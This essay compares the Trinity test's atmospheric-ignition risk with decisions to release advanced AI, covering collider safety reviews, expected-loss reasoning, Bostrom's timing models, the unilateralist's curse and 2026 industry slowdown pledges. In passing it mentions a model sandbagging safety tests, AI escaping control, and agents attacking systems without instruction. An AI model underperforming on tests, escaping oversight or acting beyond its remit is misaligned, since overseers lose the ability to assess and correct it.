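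Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that there is no historical evidence that the scientists raised the issue with US civilian authorities. If he is right, they decided among themselves that the risk was acceptable. Someone may have mentioned it in conversation without leaving a record, and Wellerstein doesn't accept all of Ellsberg's argument about how worried the scientists were. But nobody has produced evidence that an elected official approved the risk.

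Adolf Hitler, by contrast, did hear of a similar danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction would certainly remain under control, and getting no final answer. Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the Earth under his rule might become a glowing star. According to Nautilus, Germany failed to build a bomb because its physicists doubted that they could finish one in time to affect the war, not because of this danger.

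In 1946, the US Navy was planning an underwater nuclear explosion in the Pacific as part of Operation Crossroads. The American physicist Percy Bridgman, who won that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on high pressures, worried that it might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote to Bethe that the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. He worried mainly that if the public later learned that scientists had been careless with such a risk, it might turn against them and suppress scientific freedom.

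A colleague forwarded Bridgman's letter to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, but nobody has shown that it changed the plans. Bethe discussed the question that March in an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Admiral William Blandy, the commander of the tests, correctly assured the public that the bomb would not start a chain reaction in the water, blow out the bottom of the sea or destroy gravity. But Wiescher notes that while the military publicly denied the danger, the government kept Teller's concern about larger bombs secret.

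Secrecy also affected the scientists who later tested the theory. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who took the measurements, said nobody told him directly what they were for.

### Later checks

Zucker's measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. In 1951, before the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, Teller also had another group, led by Gregory Breit, redo the calculation from first principles. The group improved some of the methods and reached essentially the same conclusion.

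In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory concluded that no explosion could set off a self-spreading reaction in the Earth's atmosphere or oceans. To sustain one, the oceans would need about 20 times their actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Even then, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

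Bethe was therefore right that Trinity could not have ended the world. But the physicists decided to go ahead in 1945, without most of this evidence. A driver who runs a red light without looking is careless even if no other car is coming. So the defense of the Manhattan Project has to be that its members investigated the risk thoroughly enough before the test.

### When the calculation may itself be wrong

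Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a tiny calculated risk can be misleading. When an expert puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, this is really the chance on the assumption that the argument is sound. But the theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made an arithmetical mistake. The full risk has two parts:

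total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind it is flawed, in which case the risk of disaster would be 1%. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the calculated risk, and more than three times the limit Buck attributed to Compton. A more precise calculation that lowered the calculated risk to one in a trillion would hardly change the total, but checking the argument for mistakes could lower it a great deal.

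These numbers are only illustrative, and the 1% is especially hard to estimate. A flaw in the reasoning doesn't make a disaster likely, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Bethe could have pointed out that even if Konopinski had made a mistake, other facts about nuclei would still have made ignition unlikely.

Wartime physicists made large errors about fusion in both directions. In 1942 they thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, but later found this very difficult. That mistake led them to overestimate the danger, because air is much harder to ignite than deuterium. They also underestimated how readily deuterium fuses with tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen. When a team at Purdue University measured this in 1943, Bethe for a time "simply did not believe" the results, according to Chadwick and colleagues. Later measurements at Los Alamos put the rate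 at about a hundred times that of deuterium fusing with itself. The exaggerated assumptions in LA-602 were a sensible precaution against a similar surprise with nitrogen.

Most activities have no plausible way of ending the world, so the risk would be negligible even if the argument for their safety were wrong. Ord and colleagues' reasoning therefore doesn't prohibit everything that someone might be mistaken about. But Teller had described a specific mechanism, and competent physicists had taken it seriously enough to do calculations. In such a case it makes sense to have outsiders look for errors and to find a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. The Manhattan Project did some of this when Bethe and Konopinski worked on the problem separately, but they were colleagues who relied on much the same theory and had no measurements of nitrogen fusion.

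### Safety reviews of particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their idea on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that its collisions might create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists never published odds for this disaster. But in a talk at Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰, a 1 followed by 40 zeros.

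Nobody can be that sure of a chain of reasoning. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a serious mistake would be 10²⁸ times larger than Mangano's figure. His figure may be what the theory predicts, but it doesn't measure how confident anyone should be that the collider is safe.

Physicists had a better argument, which relies much less on the details of theory. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years at energies comparable to or higher than those in colliders, without destroying them. However, a particle made by a cosmic ray usually passes straight through the planet, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. The Earth's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. Physicists therefore also relied on the survival of dense stars, which would trap even fast-moving black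 holes.

An earlier review, in 1999, concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One fear was that it would produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that converts ordinary nuclei into more of itself. Four physicists, including Robert Jaffe and Frank Wilczek, concluded that the collider was safe. But *The Strange Matter of Planetary Destruction* quotes them as saying that if a dangerous strangelet did exist, they knew of "no barrier" to its rapid growth.

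Unlike LA-602, the collider reviews were public, so critics could attack them. Publicity may also have made physicists more guarded. Some people who have read both LA-602 and the Brookhaven review find LA-602 more candid, and suspect that this is because it was written for other scientists with clearance, while the Brookhaven review had to reassure the public. One commenter in *History is always for someone and for some purpose*, a discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias, doubts that secrecy made the difference. The commenter also objects to secret reviews in general, because the public would have to trust scientists whose funding depended on finding the risk acceptable. This objection seems right, and it also applies to public reviews if the people who want to run the experiment choose the reviewers.

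### Comparing Trinity with AI

Häggström considers Trinity a striking predecessor of the choice facing AI companies. He compares the end of LA-602 with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI wrote there that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks", and it still released the model in 2023.

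Häggström implies that the physicists finished LA-602 before the test and went ahead despite its last sentence, which calls for further research, but they wrote that sentence a year after the test. Scientists also end all sorts of papers with such calls. His underlying point still holds, because the physicists detonated the bomb before anyone had measured how nitrogen fuses.

The greatest difference is that physicists could check the danger at Trinity with a calculation. They knew which reaction could ignite the atmosphere and what would stop it, and they could exaggerate the danger in every uncertain number to see whether the answer changed. AI developers have no equation that predicts whether a system will seek power. Nitrogen also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, whereas Häggström notes that a model might deliberately perform badly in a safety test to appear less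 capable. Developers could then rely on the test only if they already knew the model was honest.

AI developers therefore have to rely on expert judgments, which vary widely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* and argues that the two cases differ only in degree. The engineers who warned against that launch had no large trials to draw on either, and people who can't avoid a choice have to use whatever estimates they have. The paper also notes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Someone who already estimates the risk at 10% has reason to worry even if the argument contains no hidden error. Ord and colleagues' warning about such errors would apply to a developer that claimed to have shown the risk was negligible.

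The physicists thought they had reduced the risk almost to nothing before they proceeded, though how much risk would be acceptable is a separate question. The board in version B of the earlier example proceeds while believing that the chance of extinction is 10%, so Trinity is not a precedent for its decision. If Compton really did set a limit of three in a million, the board is accepting a risk more than 30,000 times that limit.

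The physicists also had a better excuse than AI companies do for not consulting the public. Asking people about the atmosphere would have revealed the bomb to the enemy. This doesn't explain why they apparently told no civilian leader, since the president could have kept the secret. Compton and Oppenheimer had originally pressed on for fear of a German bomb, but Germany surrendered two months before the test, while the war with Japan continued. AI companies also compete with one another, but the public already knows about their work, and their executives discuss its dangers in interviews. They could ask for permission without revealing how their systems work.

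Trinity was a single test, but larger bombs followed, and LA-602 had warned that the margin of safety shrank at higher temperatures. Physicists had to look at the question again for underwater tests and hydrogen bombs. Weaver and Wood eventually found an answer that covered every bomb anyone could build. AI companies release new models every few months, and no comparable result exists for AI, so an argument that one model is safe may not apply to its more capable successor.

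The physicists at Los Alamos were building a weapon to kill people, and some of their colleagues left or protested over that, but nobody there wanted the test to ignite the atmosphere and end the world. In this respect the physicists resembled the board in version B, and Trinity offers no parallel to the board in version A.

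## How large a risk to everyone a few people may take

The physicists went ahead with the Trinity test because they thought the chance of igniting the atmosphere was almost zero. Hardly any activity has a risk of exactly zero, so a rule against endangering humanity has to allow some very small chance of disaster. One way to decide how small is to calculate expected deaths.

Suppose releasing an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected death toll is 8,000, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But road traffic kills more people than that every three days, and few people want to ban cars. Judging whether the risk is too high therefore requires comparing the expected deaths with the benefits. Counting future people makes the expected loss far larger. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's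 estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. With that figure, the same one-in-a-million chance means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive.

Many philosophers distrust this kind of multiplication. It resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. If the imagined loss is large enough, it determines the answer however unlikely it is, and nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion. Häggström thinks crossing a street has more than a one in 10³⁰ chance of starting a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. Bostrom's much larger estimates of the future population assume that people settle other galaxies or live as software. On some of these, even a one in 10³⁰ chance would mean an expected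 loss of trillions of lives, so nobody could justify crossing a street. Häggström gives the 8,000 expected deaths serious weight, but he doesn't think they alone prohibit a release.

These doubts are about tiny probabilities, so they don't help the board in version B, where the chance of extinction is 10%. Patients and investors regularly make sensible decisions about 10% risks.

### Aaronson's Faust parameter

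In February 2023 Scott Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI, suggested in *Should GPT exist?* that people could state their own limits as a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%, mainly out of curiosity. He imagined a later model discovering the true quantum theory of gravity or explaining consciousness. Aaronson also hopes that AI will save humanity from other dangers, and Häggström gives this as his reason, but it isn't part of Aaronson's definition.

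In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson said he hadn't meant the 2% as a forecast, though some readers had taken it as one. He then separately estimated a chance of around 2% that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favored continuing "with extreme caution".

A 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. A scientist may sincerely think new knowledge is worth that risk, including the risk to his own life. But a parent who cares little about quantum gravity might accept no risk at all. If a chief executive who accepts a 2% risk approves a release that carries it, he overrules everyone who would accept only a lower one.

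### How the risk adds up over many releases

If every release may carry the full 2% risk, the chance that at least one of *n* releases causes extinction is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

A 2% risk per release adds up to about 18% after 10 releases and just over 50% after 35. Häggström points out that a company that accepted 2% for one model would presumably accept it again for the next, and so would its rivals. To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, the risk from each release would have to stay below about 0.06%, or one in 1,700, and that total would have to cover the releases of all competing companies.

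The formula assumes that the risks are independent, which they probably aren't. Models from one company have much in common, so if one is safe, a similar successor probably will be too. If all 35 releases were near copies, the total risk might be barely more than 2%. But new models are usually more capable, so surviving earlier ones is poor evidence that later ones are safe. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper by Max Tegmark and three of his students, also considers repeated chances to lose control permanently. The probability of keeping control then falls exponentially over time, so society could reduce the danger by taking such chances less often as well as by making each one safer.

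Repeating a gamble that looks good on average can also lead to ruin. Suppose someone bets everything they own ten times in a row, each time with a 60% chance of doubling it and a 40% chance of losing it all. On average they end with about six times what they started with, but they have only a 0.6% chance of having anything left. In an essay quoted in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that the high average comes from "one super-amazing sliver of probability-space".

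### Rights against being put at risk

People who believe in individual rights may not want to average deaths at all, but they still have to say how large a chance of killing someone violates that person's rights. Robert Nozick raised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If any chance did, nobody would be allowed to drive a car. A threshold would avoid that, but somebody would have to explain why it belongs where it does, and Nozick doubted that a theory of natural rights could. He also discussed allowing risky acts if people compensate those they harm, but after extinction there would be nobody left to compensate.

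A threshold is easier to apply to extinction than to most other risks. A factory that exposes each of a million neighbors to a one-in-a-million risk of death would kill one person on average, even though no individual's risk is large. But when a single event would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it is the same as the risk of extinction. In version B, one decision exposes every person on Earth to a 10% chance of death, which is above any threshold that a defender of rights is likely to propose.

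Sven Ove Hansson, who raised the difficulty about vetoes, proposed a test that doesn't need a threshold. In his view, each person has a right not to be put in danger by others, but this right can be overridden if the danger is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for instance, but nearly everyone gains from having roads. The system must benefit each person at risk, so large gains for other people aren't enough. AI developers would endanger a farmer who never uses AI, but he doesn't expose them to any comparable risk. They could offer him something in return, such as cheap medicine, but someone would have to make sure he received it, and it would have to be worth more to him than the risk.

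John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that exposing people to a risk can wrong them even if no harm follows, because it takes away safe options. Someone who hides a trap on a path leaves all walkers without a safe way to use the path, even those who miss the trap. A skeptic could fairly reply that a walker who misses the trap and never hears about it has lost nothing she cares about. But people who knew about the release in version B would have to live with a danger they couldn't avoid, and on Oberdiek's view they could justifiably complain even if humanity survived.

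### Bostrom's case for accepting a large risk

Refusing every risk from AI also means letting people die whom AI might have saved. About 170,000 people die each day, most of them from disease and aging. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. Superintelligence might also help prevent wars and counter engineered diseases, so without it people might remain exposed to those dangers for longer.

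His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If AI permanently reduced everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. A launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%, still far above the 10% in version B.

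Developers could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's next model, 2.5% of people die each year from ordinary causes. Suppose research would cut a 10% risk by a tenth each year. After one year, the risk would be 9%, but 2.5% of people would have died waiting, so under the model it is better to launch immediately. If research halved the risk every year, the best delay by Bostrom's formula would be about a year and a half, when the risk would be about 3.4%. In most of his models, the best delay is no more than a few years. He suggests developing AGI quickly and then, if necessary, pausing briefly before full deployment.

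An annual death rate of 2.5% overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom uses it because it gives people an average of 40 remaining years, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of humanity a year. At that rate, waiting a year to cut the risk from 10% to 9% would, on average, save slightly more people than would die during the wait.

Bostrom also considers only people alive today, so he leaves out what future generations would lose if humanity went extinct. A commenter who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance", in a reply to readers of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the version of the paper on the forum LessWrong. The paper says that its analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

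### Who may make that trade

A patient can decide whether to have surgery, but in Bostrom's comparison eight billion patients would undergo the same operation, and it would be better for some than for others. He recognizes this and concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. This complicates the complaint that rich developers are gambling with the lives of the poor, because someone dying of an incurable disease may have the most to gain. But they gain only if the cure reaches them. A 20-year-old with 60 years ahead of her might gain only five more because her country couldn't afford the best treatments. The gamble would then shorten her life on average if the risk of death were above about 8%. A founder who expected to live for centuries could accept ten times that risk and still gain years on average.

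Bostrom mentions that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate "profits and glory", but leaves this outside the scope of his paper. This matters because those people would be choosing the risk for everyone else. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. So a developer may sincerely think the risk is worth taking when it isn't worth it for most other people.

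In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks most people would be appalled by even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. When a reader answered that they would accept 1% and seriously consider 20%, Häggström replied that people should at least "be asked for permission before we set the world on fire". Neither had polling evidence, and their disagreement is a reason to ask people. Häggström wants the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

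If Bostrom is right about the benefits, taking a year to organize a world vote might result in up to 62 million deaths, assuming AI would have prevented every death that year. But doctors face a similar problem when a competent patient refuses an operation that would save her life. They may think her foolish and try to persuade her, but they may not operate without her consent.

### Current estimates of the risk

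In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. He was responding after a colleague resigned and accused the company of developing AI recklessly, according to McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Two months later Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, estimated a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. He also thought that building AI as quickly as possible would make the chance of an AI takeover about 50%, according to Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*.

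*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects other estimates alongside Musk's 20%. Dario Amodei has given 10–25%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton recently said 10–20%, but added that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people mean extinction, and others include the collapse of civilization. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as giving his range for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which people could survive.

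Surveys of researchers give lower typical answers. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5% and their mean as 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave much higher figures. The organizers repeated the survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon", and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 figures for comparison. It reports that 241 language models, asked the same question, gave a median answer of 10%, and that their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. But the models were trained on much the same human writing, so the similarity of their answers adds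 little evidence.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that these percentages sound scientific but aren't based on data. That is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the real risk is small. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. The estimates also cover years of AI development, including systems that don't exist yet, so they don't mean that the next model has a 10% chance of killing everyone.

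### Limits in nuclear power and aviation, and the Compton constant

Older industries work to much lower limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in guidance it first developed for nuclear power, treats a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industrial plant may impose on any member of the public. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, roughly 100 times that limit. US aviation regulators expect failures that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, even though such accidents kill hundreds of people rather than everyone, as extinction would.

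Physicists have discussed even smaller risks to the whole planet. Tegmark and Bostrom once argued that the risk of a particle accelerator destroying the Earth was below one in a trillion per year, which they called "reassuringly small". That is less than one expected death per century. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* disputes their derivation, but the figure still shows how small a risk they found reassuring.

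Engineers can often check a reactor or an aircraft against its limit by testing parts and studying past failures. Tegmark wants AI companies to do something comparable. He and his students define the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI escapes human control, naming it after the limit Arthur Compton supposedly set for the Trinity test. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports Tegmark's call for companies to calculate this probability rigorously. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations* quotes him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." Tegmark's own calculation put the probability at 90%.

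An AI company has no known physics to rely on, as the Trinity scientists did, so its risk estimate could depend mostly on what it assumed about its ability to supervise the system. If several companies published estimates using the same method, outsiders could compare their assumptions and look for mistakes. They would also need a risk limit to compare the estimates with. In nuclear power and aviation, regulators set that limit, and companies must meet it to operate a plant or sell an aircraft.

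## Why the most optimistic group acts first

AI companies make their own estimates of risk and set their own limits on it. If several companies could each release a system able to replace humanity, the most optimistic one would decide for everyone, because the others couldn't prevent that company's release by holding back.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can act alone, the act happens more often than it should, even if all of them want only what is best for everyone. In one of their examples, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere, and one country does so although the other nineteen decide against it. They also cite Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia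 in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### How the chance of a mistake grows

In the model, several actors each estimate how good or bad an act would be for everyone. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If the act is actually harmful and each actor has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one of *n* actors does so is

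1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose the true value is −1. The errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds fall between −1 and +1. An actor goes ahead only if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. A single actor would therefore usually make the right choice, but the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 58% with five actors and 82% with ten.

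None of these actors is selfish or biased toward acting, and their average estimate would probably be close to the truth, but the highest estimate determines what happens. Auctions have a similar problem called the winner's curse. The winning bidder may have paid too much, because the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated the item's value. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) uses the winner's curse to introduce the topic.

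The result depends heavily on how accurate the estimates are. The chance that one of five actors would go ahead drops to 11% if the errors are half as large and rises to 84% if they are twice as large. Estimates of the danger from AI range from negligible to 90%, so some experts must be badly wrong.

Suppose five companies have equally capable systems, and releasing any of them would be a mistake. Four boards study the evidence and decide to wait. The fifth studies it just as honestly, reaches the opposite conclusion and releases its system. The theoretical model already assumes that the directors are sincere, so their sincerity doesn't protect anyone. The fifth board also has to approve a release only once, while the others must keep refusing as their systems improve.

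### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which anyone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They suggest several ways to do this.

The actors could share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. An overconfident company might then learn that a competitor's similar model had failed a test. But people often still disagree after a full discussion, and companies have trade secrets to protect.

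An actor could also discount its own favorable estimate by asking how good the act is likely to be if everyone else has judged it worse. Under the paper's assumptions, including that such acts are as likely to be good as bad, each of two actors should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. Four actors who followed this rule would carry out the harmful act in the example about 9% of the time, instead of 50%. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues on similar grounds that the curse affects only naive actors. That is correct, but one naive company among several careful ones would be enough to cause a disaster.

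Finally, actors could keep their own opinions but defer to a law, an agreed procedure or a majority vote. If all five actors in the example voted and accepted the result, they would wrongly approve the act only about 3% of the time. If they could not vote, each could try to predict what the result would have been.

For AI companies, deferring might mean that none could release a system able to replace humanity unless most of the others agreed. This would be a safeguard, but the vote would probably be biased toward release. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to act only because they decided long ago that the act was a bad idea. Someone who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous to build is unlikely to be running a company that can build it, and so would probably have no vote.

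A vote among companies also corrects only for mistakes about whether the release is a good idea. If three of five chief executives approved it, the rest of humanity would still not have given permission. Bostrom and colleagues consider moral and other reasons for letting everyone affected vote, but leave the question open.

### How far the model fits AI companies

The calculation assumes that the actors' errors are independent, but AI companies hire from the same small pool of researchers and train their models in similar ways. If half the variance in their errors came from a source common to all five actors, the chance of a wrongful release would fall from 58% to about 41%. If their errors were identical, it would be 16%, the same as for one actor. Although shared errors weaken the curse, they also make the remedies less effective. A majority vote among five boards would be wrong 16% of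 the time if their errors were identical, compared with 3% if they were independent. Companies would then need advice from people who don't share their assumptions.

The model also assumes that everyone wants the best for humanity, whereas a company gains money and prestige from releasing its system. Suppose each company counts its own profit as worth an extra 0.5, and so releases its system whenever it estimates the public value above −0.5. The chance that at least one of five companies releases the harmful system then rises from 58% to 84%. The principle of conformity can't help much with this, because it is advice for people who want to serve the common good, and restraining a company that wants the profit requires a rule that someone else enforces.

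The most serious objection to the principle is that it can also block good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this case and admit that it isn't clear whether conformity would have improved history overall. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissidents better than the failures, and that the relevant group could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted Ellsberg to publish. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats their admission as a concession that the historical record does not support them.

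In the model, the objection seems to depend on the group's voting rule. If the act's true value is +1, a majority of five actors approves it 97% of the time. But if all five must agree, there is a 58% chance that at least one blocks it. This is the curse in reverse, and it is one reason giving everyone on Earth a veto would stop nearly everything. A majority vote blocks few good acts unless most voters share a bias against them.

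Ellsberg's case also differs from a release in the consequences of a mistake. If one of the companies wrongly releases a system that replaces humanity, nobody can correct the decision. Companies that wrongly hold back a safe system can still release it later, though people who needed its cures may die in the meantime.

### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

A company that accepts all this might still think it has to act because a less careful competitor is about to. Individual employees use the same argument about their own work. Companies often cite China as the less careful competitor. Anthropic writes that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in developing AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "must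 win the AI war". Transformer notes that companies benefit from telling this story, though it could still be true.

The argument can be sound. Suppose a company thinks that its own system has a 10% chance of causing extinction and that its rival's has a 20% chance. If the rival will certainly release its system unless the company gets there first, going first halves the danger. But if there is only a 40% chance that the rival will release anything, the risk of holding back is 8%, and going first makes things worse. Going first reduces the risk only if

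company's own risk < chance that the rival releases × rival's risk

The formula assumes that going first stops the rival. If the rival releases its system anyway, people face both dangers, and the combined risk is 28% if the two are independent. So the company needs good evidence that its rival would otherwise go ahead, that the rival's system really is more dangerous, and that its own release would stop the rival or protect people from the rival's system. It must also have no safer way to do this, such as an agreement or a government ban, and it can't justify racing by pointing to a race that it is causing.

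The physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in his colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. His motives were honest and his fear was reasonable, but he was mistaken about how close Germany was to a bomb.

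The evidence about China's ability to build frontier models is disputed. *America First*, an essay in the Substack newsletter mtslive, describes the United States as the only country that can produce one, and asks whether it could slow down alone. If the United States is the only such country, fear of China is a weak reason to hurry. Even if it isn't, Anthropic's closest competitors include OpenAI and Google, which are also American. The danger of an authoritarian state building superintelligence first may be a reason for the United States to stay ahead, but it doesn't explain why American companies need to race one another.

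Dario Amodei makes a more careful version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that Anthropic's strategy, a "Race to the Top", is to show that responsible practices can succeed commercially so that competitors copy them, not to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But he concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He considers this a poor trade because he finds even Anthropic's safety standards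 woefully inadequate.

### How companies can race when all would rather wait

Suppose two companies each believe that releasing their own system now carries a 10% risk of extinction and that releasing the other's carries 20%. Two more years of research would reduce either risk to 1%, so both companies would prefer that neither release yet. But whichever company releases first shuts the other out, and a company that waits while its rival releases exposes everyone to what it sees as a 20% risk. Each company would therefore minimize the risk by releasing now if it thought its rival was more than about 47% likely to do so.

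So both companies may rush out of fear of each other, although neither wanted to. They also can't both be more careful than the other. If each is right about the other's system but too optimistic about its own, the true risk is 20%, twice what the winner believed. Felstead (2026) similarly observes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each company might think it is more careful than its competitors and conclude it should keep going.

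Companies that cared only about safety could escape this trap if they could check that the others were waiting. But a company that expects a fortune from going first may release its system even if it knows that its rival will wait. Felstead quotes the philosopher Amanda Askell and others, who describe the race as a case in which all would gain from cooperating but each thinks it is in its interest to defect. Companies in such a race would need penalties for breaking an agreement to wait, as well as inspections.

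### The slowdown calls of 2026

In 2026 the leaders of several companies publicly asked for a way out of this race. According to Felstead, Anthropic had said by June that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also argued that a pause by one company would only change which company led.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, in an incident involving the companies OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within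 6–12 months. He thought that another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

Anthropic committed by itself only to the essay's first step, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The other two steps, common limits among companies in democratic countries and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, depended on others agreeing. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied the same day, in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported the general direction.

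On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Amodei told reporters it was only a start. The accord includes no penalty for breaking it, so it does little to reassure a company that fears its rivals will cheat.

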